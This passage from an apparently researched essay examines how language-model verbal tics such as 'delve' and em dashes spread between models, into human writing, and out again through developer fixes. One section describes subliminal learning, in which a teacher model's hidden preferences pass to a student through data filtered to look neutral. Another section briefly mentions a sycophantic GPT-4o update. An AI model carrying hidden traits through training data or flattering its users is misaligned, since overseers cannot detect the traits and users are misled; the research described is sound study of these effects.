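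A change in rewards is harder to rule out. DeepSeek may have started rewarding the kind of prose that Google rewards, or it may have used Gemini to score answers, which would transfer Gemini's preferences without its text. The number and rarity of the shared phrases would help to test the first explanation. Suppose 20 phrases are typical of Gemini and each appears in 5% of other models' profiles. An unrelated model would share one of them on average. If R1-0528 shared ten and the earlier R1 shared none, similar rewards would be a poor explanation, because they would have to favour the same odd phrases by coincidence.

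Ritch's data suggest some caution about detecting distillation from outputs. In seven cases of known distillation, the median distance between student and teacher was 0.99. Before distillation, the distance between the teacher and the student's base model was 0.80. The ranges are too wide to conclude that distillation made the students less like their teachers, but this measure showed no obvious sign of distillation. Comparing weights would not help either, because Google has not released Gemini's weights, and where Ritch could compare a student's weights with its teacher's, they looked unrelated.

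Some use of Gemini's output therefore seems the most likely explanation for R1-0528's phrasing, but the phrasing cannot establish how DeepSeek used it.

### Similar answers from different developers

A phrase is harder to trace if most models give similar answers anyway. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They represented the meaning of each answer numerically and measured how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. When they compared different models' answers to the same request, the average similarity for each pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

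Some answers from different models also shared exact wording. When asked to describe slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data sources or contamination by synthetic data as possible causes, but did not test either. Human advertisers also often write "elevate your", so models could have learned such phrases independently.

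*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are close to zero because the answers are about different topics. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study.

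Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while answers in the original study scored that high two to three times as often. In their own test, the critics asked each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest used many different images, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier.

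Neither study collected human answers for comparison. The river is an old metaphor for time, and many human writers would choose it too. Models that each learned it from ordinary books would agree without learning from one another. Unusual choices are better evidence of a connection between models. If models from several developers call a story's heroine Elara, they are unlikely to have all learned the name from human writing.

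### Preferences hidden in numbers

Distillation can pass on a preference through data that doesn't appear to contain it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to choose cats.

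The instruction given to the teacher slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. If the student started from the same base model, the adjustments that help it reproduce those numbers also move it towards the teacher's other preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that both models must share a base model for this to happen. It adds that Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens.

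Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must start from the same weights for traits to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, training data or architecture, but much more weakly. They worked mostly with Pythia, a family of small open models, and compared students of a biased teacher with control students.

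| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students that beat every control | Their median gain in naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained student models with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The preference usually faded if the system prompt changed between training and testing, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did transfer the preference while training all the weights, so the training method is not the whole explanation.

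For verbal tics, this hidden route probably matters most within one developer's line, where successive models may share a base model. It could weaken a filter like the one OpenAI used to remove creature words from its training data. In a related test by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. The researchers removed text that mentioned the target animal, but the student still acquired the teacher's preference for it. Much of this transfer came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even though the names never appeared in the text. Leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the calculation reduced the transfer sharply.

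A developer that distilled its own model this way could pass on a liking for "goblin" through text that contains no goblins. A rival that received only finished answers could not copy the probabilities, and would be more likely to pick up the tic from answers that contain it. These experiments tested preferences for animals, and in a few cases for trees, colours or bands, but none measured a verbal tic.

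### Model writing on the web

The web is the only one of these routes that a developer can take unintentionally. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured how much model writing the web contains in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They sampled 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a public archive that excludes pages behind a paywall or login.

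Pew Research Center then ran the text through a program that detects AI writing. In July 2026 the program found significant signs of AI in 10% of pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages give a date, and Pew cautions that these are not a random sample of the web. The program also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which were presumably false alarms.

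The researchers also counted some typical features of AI writing in the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. These counts do not depend on the detector. They are in uses per 10,000 words, averaged over six months.

| Period | Em dashes | AI-typical vocabulary | "Not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 0.87 |
| Second half of 2023 | 4.2 | 21.4 | 1.88 |
| First half of 2024 | 5.3 | 25.7 | 1.90 |
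| Second half of 2024 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 2.08 |
| First half of 2025 | 6.3 | 24.8 | 2.52 |
| Second half of 2025 | 8.6 | 28.2 | 2.72 |
| First half of 2026 | 11.2 | 26.0 | 2.36 |

Bestvater and colleagues report that since 2023 em dashes have about doubled, AI-typical vocabulary has more than doubled and the "not just X" pattern has nearly tripled. Most of the growth in the vocabulary and the "not just X" pattern happened between the first two periods, and the first period is the least reliable because few pages could yet carry a date after November 2022. Since the second half of 2023, the vocabulary has risen by only 21% and the "not just X" pattern by 26%, while em dashes have risen by 166%.

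By early 2026, use of the listed words had fallen 8% from its peak and use of the "not just X" pattern had fallen 13%, but em dashes were still increasing. The fall in the listed words may not last, since an equally large fall in late 2024 reversed within a year. The list also mixes "delve" and "tapestry" with ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", which probably dominate the total because they are so much more common.

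The growth in em dashes is about as large as model-written text alone would produce. Suppose people still use 5 em dashes per 10,000 words and models write 35% of recent text. For the average to reach 11.2, the model-written text would need about 23 per 10,000 words (2.3 per 1,000), which is between the rates Freeburg measured for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o. This estimate also assumes that human-written and model-written pages are equally long.

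### From the web into the next model

Web text probably passes on a tic more weakly than SFT examples do, because so much human text dilutes it. Under the takeoff condition derived earlier, a rare phrase spreads only if the reward multiplies its odds by more than $1/m$, where $m$ is the inherited share of the habit. If pretraining text resembled the July 2026 sample and there were no other inheritance, $m$ would be at most about 0.1, and the reward would have to multiply the odds more than tenfold. If the pretraining text were only recent pages, $m$ would be at most 0.35, and a factor of three could be enough.

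These figures may understate the effect in one respect. A base model predicts what follows in a particular context, so it can learn how an assistant usually answers from even a small number of chatbot transcripts in its pretraining text. When the developer later trains it to act as an assistant, it may already have some of the tics of older chatbots. V3's claim to be ChatGPT could have arisen this way.

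### Rare phrases vanish and common ones stay

Training on model output also affects the phrases that compete with a tic. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. Unlikely content disappeared first, and later models produced much worse text, an effect they called model collapse. Keeping 10% of the original human text in every round made the damage much smaller.

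Sampling alone can produce the early losses. If a phrase appears in a share $p$ of passages, the chance that it is missing from a sample of $N$ passages is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

A phrase that appears in one passage in 100,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 50,000 passages. If it is absent, a model that learns only from that sample has no example of it to copy. A phrase that appears in one passage in 1,000 is practically certain to be in the sample.

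Once rewards have made a phrase common in model output, sampling is no longer likely to eliminate it. One version of Mistral Small used the equivalent of "voice barely above a whisper" 62 times in response to 96 prompts. If a successor were trained on those stories, its training data would repeat the phrase often but might lack many of the rarer ways to describe a quiet voice, so model collapse would remove some of the alternatives to the tic.

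Later work questioned whether developers train models in the way that causes collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that new model text usually joins the existing human text instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model, the error grew with every generation when new data replaced the old, but never exceeded about 1.6 times its first-generation value when the data accumulated. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models.

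Keeping old training data when new data is added protects rare phrases, because the human text that contains them remains available, but it also preserves old tics. Pages written with the models of 2024 will stay on the web after developers train newer models to stop using "delve", and future base models will continue to learn from those pages unless developers filter them out.

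## Do people copy the tics, and what happens once they notice?

People publish text under their own names that a language model wrote or edited. They also read and hear so much of this text that they may start using the words it overuses. Either could make "delve" more common in writing published under human names, and researchers have tried to separate the two effects by comparing scientific papers with unscripted speech. Since 2024 they have also been able to track the decline of "delve".

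### Excess words in scientific papers

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) measured excess word use in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. The method follows studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. For each of 26,657 words, the researchers extended the trend between 2021 and 2022 to get the expected share of 2024 abstracts containing the word, $q$, and compared it with the actual share, $p$. If a word appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022, its expected share in 2024 would be 1.3%.

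The ratio $p/q$ highlights rare words. It was 28 for "delves", 13.8 for "underscores" and 10.7 for "showcasing". The gap $p-q$ highlights common words, such as "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. Between 2013 and 2019, no word had a gap of even one point. In 2021, 190 words had a clear excess, nearly all of them about the pandemic. In 2024, 454 words did. Almost all of these were stylistic, and two thirds of the stylistic words were verbs.

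If models caused the whole excess, the gap for "potential" means at least 5.2% of abstracts were written or edited with a model. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a group raises this minimum. A group of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that authors had used a model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The true share must be higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

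Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, later tightened the estimate. Suppose a share $u$ of papers had help from a model, and a word appears in a share $p_h$ of papers without such help and $p_m$ of papers with it. The overall share is then $q = (1-u)\,p_h + u\,p_m$. Nobody can observe $p_m$ directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so

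$$u = \frac{q-p_h}{p_m-p_h} \;\ge\; \frac{q-p_h}{1-p_h}$$

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 points, but the formula gives a minimum of 17/67, or 25%. With a large enough group of words, nearly every model-edited paper will contain at least one, so $p_m$ is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share.

Holzwarth and colleagues applied this to the full text of 1.2 million biomedical papers. They estimated that authors had used a model for at least part of 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, with the monthly figure reaching 89% in December 2025. These estimates depend on extending a straight-line trend from 2018–2022 for three more years, which is risky if style was already changing, and there is some evidence that it was. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues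 (2026) studied 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They found that words began getting longer around 2021 or 2022, before the papers' authors could have used ChatGPT.

### Pasted words and adopted words

Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a "delve" that ChatGPT wrote from one an author picked up by reading ChatGPT's answers. They suspect that such copying has a much smaller and slower effect.

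The words that LLMs overuse increasingly appear together in the same papers, which supports the view that LLMs are adding them directly. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, counted twelve such terms in 2.4 million biomedical full texts. In 2022, how often a paper used "underscore" was almost unrelated to how often it used "pivotal", with a correlation of 0.03. By 2024 the correlation was 0.45. A model that edits a whole paper adds many of the words it overuses at once, while people who learn the words by exposure would probably pick them up more haphazardly.

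Speech is a better test because people can't paste a model's words into a conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found "significant" and similar words becoming more common in over 1,000 talks at machine-learning conferences. But the speakers may have read from notes that a model had helped to write, so two groups of researchers turned to podcasts.

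Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. These became about 23% more common on average, while 87 of their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Individual words varied: "surpass" more than doubled, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be chance, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. Some of the increase may reflect a change of subject, since "align" was one of the five words that rose significantly, and guests on technology podcasts now have more reason to talk about aligning AI with human values.

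Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used a much larger collection, which they have since extended to April 2026. It contains 824,634 podcast episodes that passed a test for spontaneous speech. To identify the words ChatGPT overuses, they had GPT models edit human-written texts and compared the vocabulary before and after. For each word, they then built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that matched its popularity over time before ChatGPT's release. The mix included only words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, so it estimates how the word's popularity would have changed without ChatGPT.

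In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to 44% above its control (margin 22% to 63%) between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It was about 30% above the control in education and business podcasts, 9% above in a general sample and slightly below in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common and 8 became less common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with start dates well before the release, so these words were probably not already becoming more common.

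They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People adopt words from human partners to a similar degree, so the experiment shows that this ordinary copying extends to chatbots. It does not show whether the effect lasts longer than a few minutes.

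The effect in speech is far too small to explain the change in papers. "Delve" appeared in 0.5% of one publisher's articles in 2022 and 4.9% in 2024. If researchers had adopted the word in writing to the same extent as science podcasters did in speech, its share would have risen only to about 0.7%. That rise would be about a twentieth of the actual increase, so models probably wrote most of the rest. The difference is even clearer for "underscore", which surged in papers but fell slightly in the podcasts Yakura and colleagues studied.

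### The fall of "delve"

In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched for 80 terms linked to AI in the full text of MDPI's 1.25 million articles from 2021 to 2025. MDPI publishes open-access journals in most fields. Only four of the terms became less common in 2024, but 30 did in 2025.

| Share of MDPI articles containing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
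|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| "showcasing" | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| "intricate" | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| "underscores" | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| "enhance" | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| "crucial" | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |

Other collections show the same split. At CHI, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues found that "delve" was nearly as common in papers that weren't about language models, so the peak was not due to papers about the models, which might quote their output.

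Few of the words that surged have fallen back so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,484 words in 2.5 million papers from five disciplines, without starting from a list of suspected model words. It found 796 words that surged after 2022 and kept their gains, and only 71 that rose and then dropped, including "delve", "realm" and "intricate". Another 199 declined, including plain words like "good", "show" and "happen", which models tend to replace.

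Between 2024 and 2025, the share of MDPI articles with "delve" fell by more than half, while Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of model use rose by half. Since researchers had not stopped using models, either they were removing the word or the models were writing it less often.

### Did publicity come first?

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, argue that authors were removing words such as "delve" and "intricate". In monthly counts from arXiv abstracts, these and several similar words began to decline in April 2024. Two papers had just identified some of them as signs of ChatGPT, one on peer reviews in March and one on scientific papers at the start of April. Juzek and Ward cite popular attention from the same period in posts on X from 30 March and 1 April, a blog post called "Delving into 'delve'" from 31 March and a Guardian column from 16 April. Another group of researchers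 had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, but Geng and Trotta reason that a new model would have caused a later decline, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May.

Such a quick reaction is plausible because abstracts are short and authors can change them on the day they submit. Geng and Trotta also point out that "significant", another word ChatGPT favours, kept becoming more common. They had named it in April 2024, but their paper received far less attention than the other two, with 11 citations against 87 and 58 when they compared them. "Significant" is also such an ordinary word that few readers would find it suspicious.

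The timing is good evidence that GPT-4o did not start the decline, but weaker evidence that avoidance did. Geng and Trotta show the drop in monthly plots but don't test statistically when it began, and some of the words had peaked between January and March, when hardly anyone was discussing them. Developers can also change a model between named releases, and OpenAI already knew about the overused words in April 2024.

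Newer models could explain most of the later decline in "delve", whatever started it. In Juzek and Ward's writing task, GPT-4o mini used "delves" about an eighth as often as GPT-3.5. In MDPI articles, the share containing "delve" was 4.4 points above its 2022 level in 2024 and 1.6 points above it in 2025. Dividing these increases by Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates of model use gives about 8.5 extra articles with "delve" per 100 model-assisted articles in 2024, and 2.1 in 2025. This implies a drop of about 75%, though the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different journals. A complete switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini would have produced a drop of about 87%, even if no author had removed the word. GPT-4o mini also used "underscores" 17 times as often as GPT-3.5, and that word kept becoming more common in papers.

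People who edit model text do not seem especially careful either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants were asked to revise model-written text to match their personal style. They removed every instance of "dive" and "endeavor", each of which appeared fewer than ten times, but rarely removed other words associated with AI. Researchers with a reputation to protect may be more careful.

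The best evidence that people avoid a tic comes from speech. In Yakura and colleagues' podcasts, "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below its control. By the last six months, it was 15% below in science and technology, 30% below in business and 35% below in the general sample, where the margin runs from 7% to 57%. If people had only stopped hearing the word from ChatGPT, its use should have returned to roughly the old level. The further fall suggests that some speakers now avoid it. The researchers propose the same explanation, but they also note that newer GPT models tend to delete "delve" when they edit, so people may now come across the word less often than they did before ChatGPT. Other words have not reversed, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remain above their controls.

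### A writer's choice under suspicion

A writer who wants to avoid suspicion can use the model less, or keep using it and remove the signs. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, analyse this choice mathematically. A detector, which may be a program or simply a suspicious reader, flags any text in which the amount of a tic, $z_1$, is above a threshold $\nu$. The writer gives a share $\alpha$ of the work to a model, which produces a draft that is a blend of what the model and the writer would each have written alone. The writer may then edit the draft into a final text $z$, and chooses $\alpha$ and $z$ to maximise

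$$U = Q(z) - D\cdot\mathbf{1}\{z_1>\nu\} - \gamma\,(1-\alpha) - C$$

$Q(z)$ is the quality of the text, $D$ is the penalty for being flagged, $\gamma$ is the extra effort of writing everything without the model, and $C$ is the effort of editing.

Suppose a writer's own essay would score 10 points for its content and contain three tics, while the model's would score 12 and contain ten. Each tic lowers the quality by half a point. Writing without the model takes one point of effort. Removing tics takes five points of effort to go through the text, plus 0.1 for each tic removed. The detector flags any text that contains a tic, and the penalty for being flagged is 8 points.

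| Writer's choice | Without a detector | With a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Write alone, leave the tics | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Write alone, remove the tics | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Use the model, leave the tics | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Use the model, remove the tics | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Without a detector, the writer does best by writing alone, mainly because the model's essay has so many tics, but adding a detector makes it better to use the model and clean up its text. The writer now has to check the essay for tics in either case, and removing ten is hardly more work than removing three, so the main reason for not using the model is gone. A heavier penalty would make no difference, because the writer never incurs it.

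Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that a detector will lead some writers to use a model more if, as tics increase, the effort of editing them out rises more slowly than the harm they do to quality. This cannot happen if editing cannot fool the detector, or if the detected feature improves the text, as polished grammar does. A detector can also make writing worse. If editing takes a lot of effort, a writer who relied on the model for good arguments may go back to weaker ones of their own.

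*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) offers some support for the idea that suspicion affects writers in opposite ways. In its experiment, some participants with access to a chatbot were warned that their text would be checked for AI. Several of them stopped using the chatbot, but the warned group as a whole spent more time with it and exchanged more messages with it than the unwarned group. Judges were more likely to think a human had written the warned group's texts, although automatic AI scores barely differed between the two groups.

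Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for every writer, access to a model increases use of the tic or leaves it unchanged, and a detector then reduces it or leaves it unchanged. If writing alone took three points of effort in the example instead of one, the writer would use three tics before the model existed, ten with the model and none after the detector arrived, while relying entirely on the model in both later periods. Tics can therefore disappear while model use stays the same, as seems to have happened with "delve". They can also fall below their original level, as "delve" did in podcasts.

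To see whether words rise and fall like this, the researchers sampled 3,000 computer-science abstracts a month from arXiv, from 2013 to 2025. They divided the years into nine overlapping three-year windows and, in each, picked the 100 words whose frequency changed most between the first and second years. A language model sorted these into style words and topic words. Far more style words rose and then fell in the window from October 2022 to September 2025 than in any earlier one, while the number of topic words that did so changed much less.

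Comparing the windows shows that the pattern is unusual, and the researchers did not rely on a list of words already known to have become less common. But the theorem does not identify the cause. It assumes that writers lose something by using the tic, which nearly guarantees a decline, and newer models that use the words less would produce the same curve. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge this. Their model also assumes that writers know exactly what the detector will flag, which is more realistic for "delve" than for a subtle pattern of sentence structure.

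### Trying to sound human

A writer who drops "delve" may later have to drop something else, because future models learn from human writing, including any changes people make to distinguish themselves. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva (2026) asks whether people could keep making such changes. The thesis describes two ways language models can change human language. People may take up a word because they meet it often, whatever they think of its source, or they may avoid a word because it has come to suggest something about the person who uses it. Mezeklieva compares this avoidance to the way groups that define themselves against mainstream society have to keep changing their slang as outsiders learn it.

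To test this, Mezeklieva set up chains of people, as in iterated learning. Each participant edited a news article to make it more convincing as human writing, and the edited version went to the next person. Their simulated opponent was an up-to-date language model that had already learned the editing strategies of everyone before them, so a trick that worked for one participant was not supposed to work for the next.

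Participants did not run out of ideas in any chain within the planned number of rounds. The reasons they gave for their edits did not shift in any consistent direction, although exploratory analyses suggested that some strategies may have gone in and out of favour. The vocabulary became steadily less varied, but sentence structure showed no comparable trend, and errors increased only slightly, in the early rounds. Groups that use language to set themselves apart usually invent new words, but these participants mostly simplified. Mezeklieva suggests this was because they had no way to coordinate. People can delete a fancy word without coordinating, but a new slang word signals membership only if others recognise it.

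The participants judged for themselves whether their edits made the text sound more human, so the experiment shows that people can keep finding changes they believe in, but not that those changes would convince a reader. They also had only one goal, while most writers have others too. Real papers are moving in the opposite direction. At CHI, a length-adjusted measure of vocabulary variety was 19% higher in 2024–2026 than in the previous three years. If many authors were avoiding AI's style as these participants did, the effect was too weak to show in the conference's overall vocabulary.

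### People who wrote this way already

A stigma on "delve" or the em dash also affects people who never got it from a model. Thelwall and Kousha estimate how often the presence of a word in a 2025 article is due to a model, assuming that models caused the whole increase since 2021:

$$\frac{p_{2025}-p_{2021}}{p_{2025}}$$

The result is 97% for "underscores", 78% for "delve" and 51% for "crucial". A reader who treated "delve" as proof of AI would therefore be wrong about where the word came from in more than one article in five, and a reader who did the same with "crucial" would be wrong in about half. A model may still have edited other parts of those articles.

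Readers are generally poor at telling whether a model wrote a text. Mezeklieva cites a study in which internet users identified texts by GPT-3.5 and by people with 51–52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. People who often use models for writing can do much better. In another study, the majority vote of five such people was right about 299 of 300 articles. Even mistaken suspicion can affect how readers judge a text. Mezeklieva also describes an experiment in which people rated the same creative writing as less enjoyable and lower in quality when they believed a model had written it or helped.

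Writers can protect themselves by giving up forms they have always used, which Jagadeesan and colleagues treat as another kind of editing burden. Some writers refuse to do this. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a paper on how people identify AI writing in practice, cites a 2025 Salon essay titled "AI Can't Have My Em Dash".

The burden falls unevenly on native and non-native speakers. Before ChatGPT, authors in mainly English-speaking countries used the words on Holzwarth and colleagues' list much more often than authors elsewhere, probably because many of the words reflect a large English vocabulary. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared. The researchers estimate that authors had used a model in 37% of papers from English-speaking countries and 72% of the others. Models have given many non-native speakers a more fluent style just as parts of that style have become suspect.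 Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may also find it easier to notice and delete words that sound unnatural. If so, non-native speakers would be caught more often even if both groups used models equally.

### Notoriety or sheer frequency?

In the MDPI figures, common terms were less likely to decline than rarer ones, which does not fit some models of fashion, where people abandon a word because it has become too common. Of the 80 terms, 23 appeared in at least a tenth of articles in 2024. Only two of these, "intricate" and "thus", declined the following year, and "thus" had been declining since 2021. Of the 57 less common terms, 28 declined. Readers' reactions to how much a word had grown do not explain which terms declined either. Between 2022 and 2024, "delve" became ten times as common and "underscores" 22 times as common, but "delve" then declined while "underscores"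 kept rising.

Notoriety predicts somewhat better which words declined. Thelwall and Kousha's list includes six of the words that the two well-known papers singled out in spring 2024. In 2025 "intricate", "showcasing", "meticulous" and "commendable" fell, "pivotal" stayed level and "innovative" rose slightly. The list also includes three words from Geng and Trotta's less noticed paper, "crucial", "comprehensive" and "enhance", and all three rose. But publicity may not be the only reason for the difference, because the four words that fell were also rarer than the others, and a rare word is easier to notice and to do without.

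The rise and fall of "delve" does not settle the matter. Its log-odds in MDPI articles rose by 1.5 in 2023 and 0.8 in 2024, then fell by 0.9 in 2025. Theories based on novelty or copied preferences predict that growth slows before the peak, which fits these figures. But the yearly figures would look the same if use of the word had grown steadily until April 2024 and then suddenly dropped.

The most informative cases are forms that became notorious while models went on producing them.

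| Form | Publicly associated with AI? | Use by newer models | Latest trend in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | Yes, from spring 2024 | Much lower in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5 | Falling |
| "underscore" | Yes, at least among researchers | Much higher in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5 | Rising |
| Em dash | Yes, from around 2024 | Higher up to GPT-4.1, then lower in OpenAI's models | Rising |
| "significant" | Less than the others | Not compared | Rising up to the end of 2024 |

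The em dash kept spreading even though it is probably more notorious than any single word except "delve", which suggests that notoriety alone isn't enough to make a form decline. Czuma found it in 23.5% of medical preprints in the third quarter of 2025, above the average for that year. At CHI, dashes of all kinds rose from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, higher than in any earlier year of the conference, though this is only one year's increase. Pew's counts of web pages were also still rising in early 2026.

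Model output therefore seems to affect the wording of papers more than people's opinion of that output does. Notoriety may well have started the decline of "delve", and it best explains why the word's use in speech fell below its old level. It may also work indirectly, by prompting developers to change their models. The em dash will be a further test, because OpenAI's newer models use it much less than GPT-4.1 did, while the Claude models tested in 2026 still used it heavily. If model output matters more, dashes should decline first among authors who use ChatGPT. If Claude's users start dropping them just as quickly, avoidance would be the better explanation.

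## How do developers remove a tic, and does another take its place?

The quickest way for a developer to address a tic is to add a line to the system prompt. Developers can also block phrases while the model writes, retrain the model, filter its training data or change the reward. These fixes are slower but usually last longer. After any of them, the model may still express the same style in other words.

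### Instructions in the system prompt

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see which phrases it has tried to ban. In 2024 it used the prompts to instruct Claude not to open with filler affirmations, as Hackaday reported in *all system prompts for anthropics claude revealed* (2024). A year later it targeted flattery in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4. *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) quotes a rule against starting an answer by calling a question or idea "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent" or anything similar. The post attributes the rule to the trouble over a sycophantic update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

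The February 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 banned "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The April prompt for Opus 4.7 dropped the ban, presumably because the new model no longer had the habit (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). But the same three words appear in the September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which now gives the reason that such words "come off as disingenuous" (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). The habit may have returned, or Anthropic may have reused old wording for a different model.

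Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, has the longest list of bans. It still bans the three words, and it also bans asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y" framing, sentences that build up to a reveal after a colon, scare quotes around invented labels, and stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat".

*comparing system prompts across claude versions* describes such system-prompt rules as hot-fixes, which the developer adds after training and drops once the next model has learned the behavior. For example, Claude 3.7's prompt warned against hackneyed imagery in poems, and the post suggests that reinforcement learning made the warning unnecessary in Claude 4. *evolution of claude system prompts* reports that the rule against flattery is gone too.

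A prompt rule takes very little effort to add and works on a model that is already in use. But Anthropic's *System Prompts* notes that updates to the app prompts do not apply to the API, through which other companies build products on Claude. Models also follow such rules inconsistently, as GPT-4.1 did with Freeburg's ban on em dashes.

Forbidding a phrase by name may encourage it, a risk that Paech and colleagues call the pink elephant problem. The Opus 5 prompt also contains several asides between em dashes and uses the word "genuinely" in another rule. Models tend to imitate the style of the text before them, so this may weaken the ban, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

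The wording of a ban matters as well. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested 20 models that overuse names such as "Elara" in stories. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference, and 13 of the 20 models repeated names slightly more. Telling each model to avoid its own 20 most common names, which were listed in the instruction, reduced repetition sharply.

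### Blocking a phrase as the model writes

A developer can also make it impossible for a model to write a phrase. The simplest method is to set the probability of the phrase's first token to zero, but that token usually begins many other words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "catatonic" also removes "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 patterns from Gemma 3 12B in this way, its writing score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

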